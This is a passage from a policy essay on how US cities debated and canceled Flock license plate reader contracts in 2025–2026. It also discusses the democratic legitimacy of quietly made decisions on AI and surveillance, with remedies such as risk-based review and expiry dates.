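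Cities also learned that they did not control who searched their data. Mountain View's police chief disclosed in January 2026 that unauthorized agencies had been searching the city's records for more than a year, and the council unanimously canceled the contract the next month (San José Spotlight, 2026). Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed its 16 license plate readers in October 2025 (City of Cambridge, 2025). Flock's technicians then installed two more without the city's knowledge because nobody had canceled an old work order.

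Flock drew some of its attention by accident. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, traces several cancellations to a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs with Ring, Amazon's home camera brand. Flock had no part in the advertisement, but Ring had been planning to work with the company and dropped the plan during the uproar.

By August the debate was mainly about misuse by police officers. According to Gioino's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026), a Washington Post investigation found more than 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to follow former partners. Florida then barred the cameras from state highways, and the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock's. The Texas order came just before a report that one agency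 had secretly spent $30 million, raised by a tax on car insurance, on a Flock network, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

### How many places canceled

Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021. By late August 2026, it had recorded 165 of these departures that year, including 90 in August, about four times as many as in July (TechSpot).

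The newest count comes from the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers. Its database listed 284 cancellations between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. The database excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Secure Justice's count can include those places, so the total by its definition was probably higher.

Flock said in August that it was growing despite the departures, with new city customers outnumbering non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. Of the 5,000 communities it counts as users, 214 departures is about 4%, and 284 is just under 6%.

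Both percentages are rough, partly because the numerator comes from Flock's critics and the denominator from Flock itself. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes temporary suspensions, and it counts institutions as well as cities and counties. The Institute for Justice lists Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice each. Flock has not defined a "community", and Michigan Public (2026) describes Flock's customers as more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. Common Dreams (2026) cites a lower count from a project that found 82 terminations from August 2021 to May 2026, before the summer surge.

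The bigger problem is that 4% is the share of all customers that left, including those that never held a debate. Nobody has counted how many of the 5,000 communities debated their cameras, but if 1,000 did, the 214 departures would be equal to 21% of that number.

Flock's ratio is also hard to check. With the 165 departures Secure Justice counted, ten to one would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months, and Flock has not published the number. The company may also define non-renewal narrowly, leaving out customers that ended their contracts early. The Institute for Justice classed 21 of the 30 cancellations it counted for October as early terminations.

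In 14 of those 30 entries, the decision involved a vote by a council, board or similar body. In ten, a police chief, sheriff or mayor announced the end of the program, and in the other six, the entry doesn't identify who decided. Many officials thus reversed a quiet purchase without a public vote, and they may have made the purchase the same way.

### Four cities that debated their cameras

Four cities that held open debates in 2026 reached very different results.

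| City | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dunwoody, Georgia (April) | Renewed Flock for 12 months, unanimously | Better terms |
| Los Angeles (October) | Took up a police commission decision, 10–4 | Delay of a free trial |
| San Diego (November) | Ended the program, 7–0 | Rejection |
| Fresno, California (December) | Replaced Flock with a rival, Axon, unanimously | Change of vendor |

About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its sustainability department wanted for data on traffic and parking. Police did not realize for more than a year that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, residents objected, and the system was turned off in 2020, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant advocacy group that fought the cameras.

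In 2022 the city put surveillance tools under a public oversight ordinance. The following year it signed a new contract for streetlight cameras and license plate readers without competitive bidding. The city eventually had 500 cameras, linked to Flock's software.

In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board urged the city council to stop using license plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) also concluded that Flock and the police were breaking the city's surveillance ordinance. That December the council heard nearly six hours of testimony and debate and voted 5–3 to keep the readers.

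Eleven months later, the San Diego City Council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the city's license plate reader program. Several members had changed their positions around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off a fixed plate reader network.

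The council had also debated openly and at length before the December vote, so debate alone can't explain the change. The new evidence of misuse and the national backlash are more likely explanations. The earlier hearing may still have helped by putting the critics' warnings on record before events seemed to confirm them.

Tempe, Arizona, ended its $80,000 camera contract in August 2026 even though its monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police but "the risk of misuse is too great." The city also decided not to look for another supplier.

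### Better terms

In February and March, the council in Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, postponed its vote on a Flock agreement after a YouTuber showed city leaders how he had hacked into the camera system. A resident then used public records to allege that a Flock employee had opened a live view from a camera at a Jewish community center. He said employees had looked at cameras in its fitness center, pool area and gymnastics room. The city's new contract no longer lets Flock use its camera network for demonstrations, Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* reports.

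The residents got a concession, since without the delay the council might have renewed the contract with the demonstration clause still in it. But in the same meeting the council bought more from Flock, including a $200,000 drone program and a $15,000 system for emergency calls. Open debate can therefore improve a contract and still end with more surveillance.

San José took a similar middle course in March 2026, when its council voted unanimously to keep the cameras but scale back parts of the program, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

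The controversy also changed terms for cities that never debated the subject. Flock cut its default data retention period from 30 days to seven and began requiring officers to enter a case code before they search. Counting cancelled contracts misses these changes, which may affect more people than the cancellations do. The case code is a modest safeguard, though, since an officer who wants to track a former partner can enter a false one.

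### A change of vendor

Fresno residents campaigned for nearly a year against Flock, which supplied the city's license plate readers. On December 3, 2026, the council ended the relationship by unanimously approving a five-year, $26.6 million agreement with Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras. The agreement includes 88 plate readers that will replace Flock's by February (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

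The deal covers much more than plate readers, including AI software that handles routine non-emergency calls, so its price isn't comparable with the roughly $1.5 million that Fresno's police requested for Flock in 2024. The council debated the agreement for two and a half hours and said the cameras could not go live until it had passed an ordinance on their use. Council member Mike Karbassi, who is helping to revise that ordinance, explained the vote: "What I cannot do is take away a tool" that police had long used to solve crimes.

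Many residents had objected to plate readers in general, but the council addressed only the narrower complaint about Flock. Stanley warns that replacing Flock with a competitor won't necessarily solve any of the privacy problems. The complaint in Santa Cruz and Mountain View was about who could search the data, and a new contract can still help if it limits that access. Fresno's council bought the equipment before agreeing on such limits.

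Other governments have refused to replace Flock with another vendor. Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract in September 2026 and turned down Axon cameras at the same time. Albany, California, voted against license plate readers from Motorola three days before its Flock contract expired.

Los Angeles falls between these outcomes. In July 2026 its police department said it would not renew its contract with Flock because the contract gave the company ownership of the data. An audit had also found that in two months the department had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Also in July, the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, decided to require public input and a board vote for new plate reader contracts.

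In September the board voted 3–0 to approve a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon, and separately approved a free three-month trial of Axon cameras on streetlights. On October 6 the city council voted 10–4 to take jurisdiction over a board decision and sent the trial to a committee, according to *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). The vote was mainly about the trial, not the $235 million contract. Council member Bob Blumenfield, who voted no, was willing to examine the policy in committee but did not want to delay a project that staff had spent a long time preparing.

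The council stepped in before the trial started, so refusing it would not have taken away a tool detectives were already using, whereas rejecting Detroit's facial recognition renewal would have.

### What surveillance ordinances require

A surveillance ordinance makes this kind of review routine, so it does not depend on a scandal. Seattle's 2013 ordinance, the first, required city departments to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance equipment and to write rules for using it. In 2017 the council replaced it with a stronger law that also covered equipment already in use.

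Later ordinances follow the same pattern, which Crump describes in three stages. An agency takes set steps before it acquires a technology, writes a policy for using it, and submits to periodic review by the public and elected officials.

Most evidence on whether the ordinances work comes from case studies, which suggest that the ordinances often change purchases but seldom block them. Berkeley's review led to stronger contract terms on data before the council rejected the larger package, and Oakland's residents wrote the privacy policy for the city's surveillance center. New York City's law mainly produces documents because the council does not vote on the technology.

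Even documentation can be incomplete. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft examined Seattle's 2017 surveillance law and found notable cases in which city employees did not recognize that a technology it covered relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council reading a report with that omission would not learn that software was making some of the judgments.

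San Diego police put 54 technologies up for review together, and a council committee approved them all in one 4–0 vote (Bremer, *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police*, 2025). This process was uncomfortably close to a consent agenda, although the committee heard more than two hours of comment and debate. In April 2026, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board decided to report on the plate readers separately from the other 53 technologies (*Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026).

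The ordinance's other weakness is that police can decide a purchase falls outside it. In December 2025, the month of the council's 5–3 vote, San Diego police signed a contract for Flock Nova, the investigative software that Palm Springs also bought. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the following April that police had not submitted the contract for review and said it was exempt.

Supporters of ordinances could answer that San Diego's law still worked. It gave critics an official body that had found violations a year before the council acted, and an annual report to criticize. In December 2025, a day after the hearing, council leaders asked police to look at other suppliers (LaCava and Lee (2025), in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*), which was a partial concession to the side that had lost.

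Most cancellations, however, happened in places where no ordinance required a review. The ACLU counts 26 places with such an ordinance, and even if all of them had canceled, they would account for fewer than one in ten of the Institute for Justice's 284 entries. Ordinances guarantee a hearing before a purchase, when few people are usually paying attention. The cancellations came later, after the cameras had become a national issue.

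### Why the comparison cannot prove cause

Debate may not have caused the cancellations, because places that debated their cameras differ from those that did not. The places that held debates may have had more active residents, or council members who already had doubts. The debate could have resulted from opposition that would have ended the contract anyway.

Other events during the same months may also have affected decisions about contracts. Hewitt, Texas, ended its contract with Flock because it lost state funding, and several Florida counties ended theirs after the state revoked permits for cameras on its roads. In St. Louis County, Minnesota, the sheriff decided not to renew after thieves took half the county's cameras. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says people with concerns should take them to their city council, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing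 Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

Cancellations also lead to other cancellations. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the system was "less useful" once other local governments had left. Five police agencies in Wisconsin announced their departure in a joint statement. Because these decisions are not independent, counting each one separately overstates the evidence that public debate changes decisions.

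Quiet renewals, like quiet approvals, seldom reach the news, and the cancellation trackers do not list them. These sources therefore lack the right comparison group, which is every community whose contract came up for renewal in the same period.

Contract expiry dates could help test whether public attention changes decisions. Cities signed most of these contracts years earlier, so the expiry month has little to do with local opinion in 2026. Researchers could compare similar cities whose contracts expired in June with those whose contracts expired in September, after the August surge in attention. If many more of the September group left, rising attention would be the likely reason. Researchers would also need to count early terminations in both groups, since a city can leave before its contract ends.

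That study would measure the effect of attention. To measure the effect of deliberation, researchers would have to compare cities that faced the same news in the same month, where some held a hearing and others left the decision to the police chief. They could then check whether hearings led to more cancellations or mainly to different contract terms.

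## Democratic legitimacy

Even if hearings seldom change a contract, people can fairly object to living under a decision they had no chance to dispute. Whether a decision is legitimate is therefore a separate question from whether debate would have changed it. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Fritz Scharpf (1998) describes legitimacy in terms of the arguments that can justify a government's power and so give people a moral duty to obey decisions they dislike. A Brentwood driver who objects to license plate readers can hardly leave the city without passing one, so on this account the legitimacy of the readers depends on how the city could justify them to that driver.

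The charge against low-salience channels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should be able to learn the reasons for a consequential rule and challenge it.
2. Low-salience channels settle consequential rules about AI.
3. These channels give people too little chance to do either.
4. So the rules lack full legitimacy.

The word "full" limits the conclusion. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still think that the rules are lawful, that people should obey them and that some are good.

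### Standards of legitimacy

Scharpf builds on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy is government by the people, in which binding decisions come from the preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy is government for the people, which serves the common interest by solving shared problems and preventing officials from using their power to benefit themselves or their favorites.

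Waymo's move into Los Angeles did badly on input legitimacy but well on output legitimacy. Residents had no say in whether the service should come, because state staff approved it by letter, but the cars have had far fewer serious crashes than Waymo estimates for human drivers. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, held that success on one dimension cannot fully make up for a deficit on another, though a later Scharpf essay gave output priority. De Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, go further, arguing that good performance makes a government desirable, not democratically legitimate. That seems right for Los Angeles, where a good crash record is a reason to want robotaxis but doesn't settle who was entitled to let them in. Results can also arrive late, as in Arkansas, which cut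 disabled people's care in January 2016 and replaced the faulty algorithm three years later.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) adds a third standard, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between public demands and results. It covers how well the process works, whether officials answer for their decisions, how much the public can see, and how open the process is to outside groups. Schmidt separates transparency from accountability, which also requires a particular body to scrutinize the decision. Oakland's staff were transparent about their surveillance center in 2010, but the council committee that approved it asked no questions.

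Schmidt argues that a good process can't make up for bad policy or for ignoring voters, but a biased or incompetent process damages trust even in a policy that works. Seattle's wireless network might have helped emergency crews when phones failed. The mayor kept it switched off after police had given the council an incomplete description of it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to authors and editors. As authors, they elect representatives who look for policies the public has reason to support, which protects them against missing good policies. As editors, they challenge policies that serve only a narrow interest, including those insiders have arranged out of public view, which protects them against getting bad ones.

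Residents have some control over a consent item that they let pass, provided they could have understood it and objected, just as an editor who could have stopped an article shares responsibility for printing it unchanged. Savannah's entry for "Agency Management Software" failed that test, so it would be wrong to treat residents' silence as approval. Pettit's conditions for this kind of control are reasons that all sides accept as relevant, a government that is open about what it does and why, and forums that people trust to judge complaints impartially.

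Cristina Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) objects to asking citizens for blind deference, which means accepting someone's decisions with no reason to expect them to match what one would have chosen after reflecting on the relevant information. A voter who tosses a coin to pick a candidate defers blindly, but one who knows little about taxes and picks a candidate with similar values does not. Lafont accepts delegation, but doesn't think the right to withdraw consent later is enough, because people who hand every decision to a dictator are not living in a democracy just because they could change their minds.

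The EU's draft standard on AI risk lets a company that sells hiring software decide how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject. Reducing errors costs the company money, while applicants bear most of the harm, so they have little reason to expect the company to choose the limit they would. Leaving the decision to the company therefore requires something close to blind deference. Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, objects that Lafont's ideal demands too much thought from ordinary citizens and neglects the value of deferring to people who know more. This criticism of the ideal is fair, but it doesn't undermine the applicants' complaint, because they could easily understand the choice if anyone asked them.

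### Testing the premises

The first premise can't reasonably require a hearing for every decision. Scharpf's 2003 paper sets a sensible limit by tying the need for justification to what people stand to lose. A policy that interferes with life, liberty, property or deeply held values needs a stronger defense than one that harms nobody. An agency needs little justification for using a grammar checker, but a very strong one for using software that cuts a disabled person's care by 43%. The challenge can take place before a court or an ombudsman instead of a council, as long as that body can change the outcome.

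The second premise is true of some consequential rules, such as the White House's safeguards for federal AI, but legislatures decided others in open votes, so critics have to make the charge about particular decisions.

The third premise varies most. About 1,000 people signed up to help shape the EU's code of practice, and Berkeley held 23 public meetings on its police technology. Other decisions gave outsiders no chance to take part. The table compares one case from each channel by whether the people affected could know about the decision, understand it, object in time and get it reversed.

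| Case | Know? | Understand? | Object in time? | Get it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent agenda: Oakland's surveillance center, 2010 | Yes, by reading a list of 65 items | Mostly; a staff memo mentioned a "citywide system" | Yes, but nobody did | Partly, after protests four years later |
| Procurement: free trials of Clearview's facial recognition, 2019–20 | No; some police departments didn't know either | No | No | Sometimes, if the department found out and banned it |
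| Agency guidance: the EEOC's removal of its AI hiring advice, 2025 | Only afterwards | Lawyers could; many job applicants probably could not | No | Not by applicants; a later chair could restore it |
| Technical standards: the EU's draft on AI risk, 2026 | Yes, during the public enquiry | With difficulty | Yes, for a few months | Hard; it would take the committee, the Commission, or an objection from Parliament or a member state |

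The charge holds for the Clearview trials and the EEOC's removal of its advice, because the people affected had no chance to object beforehand. It is weaker for Oakland's vote, where the fault lay more with the elected members than with the consent calendar. The EU draft falls in between, because anyone could comment on it but few job applicants would have recognized that a document on risk management concerned them.

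### Authorization by elected bodies

Defenders of these channels can reply that the officials got their powers from elected bodies whose members voters can replace. A council can cancel a contract. Scharpf points out that a legislature that has made an agency independent can usually still pass an ordinary law to reverse the agency's choices or end its independence.

This reply is strongest when the legislature raised the question and chose who would answer it. The AI Act required the European Commission to write guidelines on banned practices, so the Commission did not usurp the legislature's power by writing them. The reply also has some force for Medicare's AI reviews. Congress had given the agency only a general power to run pilots, but the Senate later voted against taking up a repeal, which put members on record and gave the program more authority than it had at first.

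The reply is weak when officials use a general power to settle something that no elected body considered. New Orleans accepted predictive policing software as a gift, and key council members didn't know about it. A council can't meaningfully approve a policy its members have never heard of. They could have ended the arrangement, but only after learning that it existed.

Procedure matters more in the United States because the law does little to limit how much lawmaking power Congress delegates to agencies. *Rulemaking Then and Now*, a George Mason University law review article, argues that, as a result, rulemaking procedures and judicial review became the only substantial legal obstacles to agency lawmaking. Agencies avoid the procedural obstacle when they use guidance or purchases.

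Legislation can also set policy with little public attention. The thesis *Frankensteins Bills*, which analyzes laws in France, the United States and the EU, argues that voters pay little attention to secondary provisions, so lawmakers can use them to please organized interests with little electoral risk. Fresno's council similarly first authorized its plate readers as part of a large state grant.

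### Scarce attention

Nobody can follow all of these decisions. The EU committee on AI standards has 35 documents in development. At six hours each, reading them once would take 210 hours, or more than five working weeks, and would not tell the reader about local uses of AI, such as cameras on the high street.

But contestation doesn't require everyone's attention. Pettit thinks campaign groups and social movements probably do more than elected representatives to give ordinary people the power to contest decisions. These groups follow one subject closely and can alert others. Oakland's council put off its vote in 2013 after about a dozen residents spoke. Officials also tend to take more care when they expect somebody to check their work.

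These watchers depend on specific information, such as an agenda entry that describes what the software does or a public list of the systems in use. Arkansas's notice about home care gave them no such information. Scarce attention is a good argument against a hearing on every purchase, but it makes clear descriptions more important.

### Slow rulemaking

Officials may use guidance because the full rulemaking procedure takes too long. In *Justice Denied*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the law professor Thomas McGarity (2013) calls this problem ossification. The 1946 Act required only a concise statement of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts later required detailed explanations and answers to every significant comment, while Congress and presidents added analyses of costs and of effects on small businesses. Companies now hire consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a proposed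 rule, and the agency has to answer each attack because a court might otherwise send the whole rule back.

McGarity's main example is the workplace safety agency. By his account, it issued no significant health standard after 2001 and only in 2013 proposed a limit on silica dust, which it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year. He also testified that NHTSA, the auto safety agency, had effectively given up on rulemaking unless a statute required it, and relied on recalls instead. That fits the ten years NHTSA took to propose dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars.

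Scholars disagree about how common ossification is. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) examined the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and concluded that fears of ossification were exaggerated. Critics answered that the study timed only the period from proposal to final rule, leaving out the long drafting beforehand. McGarity accepts that rulemaking works reasonably well for minor rules and many major ones, and limits the complaint to the highest-stakes rules. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity 1992) had already reported evidence that agencies were turning to less participatory methods, although Raso's later study found that agency leaders did not choose guidance strategically.

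Even severe ossification doesn't justify skipping public comment altogether. McGarity warns that agencies become much less accountable when they use guidance to escape rulemaking. Agencies often have time for a short comment period, which is a compromise between full rulemaking and no comment. Medicare's administrators, for example, announced their AI reviews six months before the start date, long enough to take comments for 60 days and spend several weeks answering them. The ossification argument is more convincing for technical settings that need frequent changes, such as the EU's computing threshold for general-purpose models.

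### Expertise

*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, an essay responding to Lafont, argues that deferring to technical experts isn't blind, because their greater knowledge gives people a reason to defer. Lafont agrees up to a point, holding that a person who knows nothing about a subject can still defer sensibly if there is reason to think the expert will decide as that person would with the same knowledge.

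Most people can defer to NIST on how often a face-matching program confuses two faces, and that figure doesn't need a public vote. But the argument for deferring to experts is weak for decisions about who should bear the errors, because measuring errors doesn't settle how many innocent people the police should stop to find one suspect.

Trust in experts also depends on knowing whom they work for, so the EU standards committee would deserve more deference if it published the names of its members' employers.

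### Quiet bargaining

Publicity can prevent political agreement. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in the newsletter Slow Boring (2021) that a "Secret Congress" passes bipartisan laws because few people are watching. On prominent issues, members of the minority party expect any popular law to help the president, so they have a reason to oppose it. On obscure issues, voting for a bill doesn't look like a win for the other side, and nobody loses a primary over it. Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy and a $305 billion infrastructure law, both from the last two years of the Obama administration. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* cites the 2021 infrastructure law as a counterexample, since it passed despite heavy attention.

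Negotiations over the Clean Air Act of 1990 suggest how privacy helps lawmakers compromise. A task force of the American Political Science Association reports that senators meeting in private disagreed about whether ten or twelve cities had to miss a smog target before stricter car standards took effect. Senator John Breaux remarked that there had to be a number in between. Either side would probably have found it harder to compromise with reporters in the room.

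In *Negotiation in the Crisis of Democracy*, Mansbridge considers private negotiation legitimate provided that corruption is low, citizens agree to the privacy, the negotiation fairly represents the relevant interests, and the negotiators publicly explain the result afterwards. The public would then learn the reasons for a deal but not every offer.

Most purchases of AI fail the test of fair representation. When a police department negotiates with a vendor, nobody represents the people whom the software will search. Nor are opponents working out a fragile compromise that privacy would protect. The EU standards committee does better, because rival companies, consumer groups and trade unions do bargain there. Its rule against identifying speakers makes sense on this view, but the committee would also owe the public an explanation of why it let companies set the limits on acceptable risk.

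Bargaining in Congress also ends with elected members voting on a public text, so voters know whom to hold responsible. A quiet approach doesn't always produce a law, as the sponsor of the Senate's autonomous vehicle bill found in 2017.

### Five remedies

A remedy that informs people of a decision may not help them reverse it, so it matters which of the four questions each remedy addresses.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | How it can fail |
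|---|---|---|---|
| Bar named technologies from consent agendas | Residents and members are more likely to notice and object | Meeting time | Free and cheap tools never reach the council |
| Set review by risk, not price | Someone examines cheap, donated and free tools | Staff time | Staff don't report a tool, or the reviewer can't refuse it |
| Fund public-interest experts on standards committees | Affected people have someone who understands the drafts and can object early | Salaries | Too few qualified people; no power to block a text |
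| Require comment periods for guidance | People can object before the guidance takes effect | A delay of weeks or months | The agency ignores the comments or never finishes the draft |
| Put expiry dates on contracts and guidance | Decisions become easier to reverse | Repeated reviews; useful tools may lapse | Officials renew them without discussion |

Barring technologies from the consent agenda takes little meeting time. A city that buys ten such tools a year and spends fifteen minutes on each would need two and a half hours. The list of barred technologies should describe what a tool does, such as identifying people, tracking vehicles or helping to decide who gets a benefit, because product names soon go out of date. The rule guarantees a separate vote, but members may still not ask good questions, as Oakland's committee showed.

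A review based on risk would reach more of the AI that cities use, since most of it arrives outside the formal purchasing process. Suppose a city receives 400 software requests a year. If a reviewer spends an hour sorting each one and 40 hours on each of the 20 riskiest, the work takes 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time job. A small town would probably have to share a reviewer with its neighbors. The city should publish the results so that residents can object.

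The EU already pays four recognized groups about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work. Paying a half-time expert to follow each of the AI committee's 35 drafts would cost another €1.75 million a year, assuming €100,000 per full-time year. The experts may be harder to find than the money. Experts who depend on the Commission for their salaries might also hesitate to criticize it, so grants should last several years and let the groups choose the experts.

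Comment periods for guidance should also cover withdrawals, since the EEOC's removal of its hiring advice affected job applicants as much as publishing it had. Agencies will sometimes need an exception for emergencies, but it should have a time limit. McGarity writes that "interim final" rules, which take effect before anyone can comment, tend to become permanent because the agency never has to finish them. Draft guidance needs a deadline too, or companies may follow it for years, as they have with some Food and Drug Administration drafts.

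An expiry date means that a system's supporters must win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to end it. A council may still hesitate to take away a tool that staff rely on, as in Detroit's vote on facial recognition. A short first term and a duty to report errors and results before the renewal would help, though suppliers may charge more for shorter contracts. The expiry date will achieve very little if the renewal is placed on the consent agenda.

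### Who would use the added procedure

Organized groups are the most likely to use any new chance to take part, as Culpepper's argument about business would predict. Suppose a contract will earn a vendor $200,000 in profit, and its errors and intrusions will cost 100,000 residents an average of $3 each. Together, the residents would lose $300,000, more than the vendor would gain. But hardly anyone will give up an evening over $3, while the vendor can afford to send someone to every meeting.

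Companies have slowed federal rulemaking by using requirements meant to make agencies more careful. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that strict procedures can worsen the problems of legitimacy and capture that they are supposed to solve. This is a good reason to keep the remedies light. A month-long comment period and a short written reply would be harder to exploit than a duty to answer every technical objection in a form that will survive in court.

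Like businesses, professions and workers can be organized interests. Doctors' associations had a strong point when they warned against paying Medicare's reviewers for refusals, but some doctors also earn money from the procedures under review. Washington, D.C.'s robotaxi bill would let rideshare drivers organize, which some would call capture and others a fair response to workers who may lose their income.

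Officials can reduce the advantage of organized groups by responding to arguments instead of counting speakers, requiring commenters to disclose who pays them, and covering the costs of testifying for people such as benefit recipients. For a tool as far-reaching as citywide facial recognition, a council could also ask a randomly selected panel of residents to study the proposal, since no group can choose who sits on it. Lafont opposes giving such panels the final decision because other citizens would have no particular reason to expect the panel's majority to share their values. She prefers that panels contribute to a wider public debate. The council would still vote and have to explain any disagreement with the panel.

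Risk reviews depend least on who attends public meetings, because staff carry them out even if nobody comes. That makes them especially useful in towns without a local newspaper or activists like Oakland's, although vendors will still try to influence which tools count as risky.
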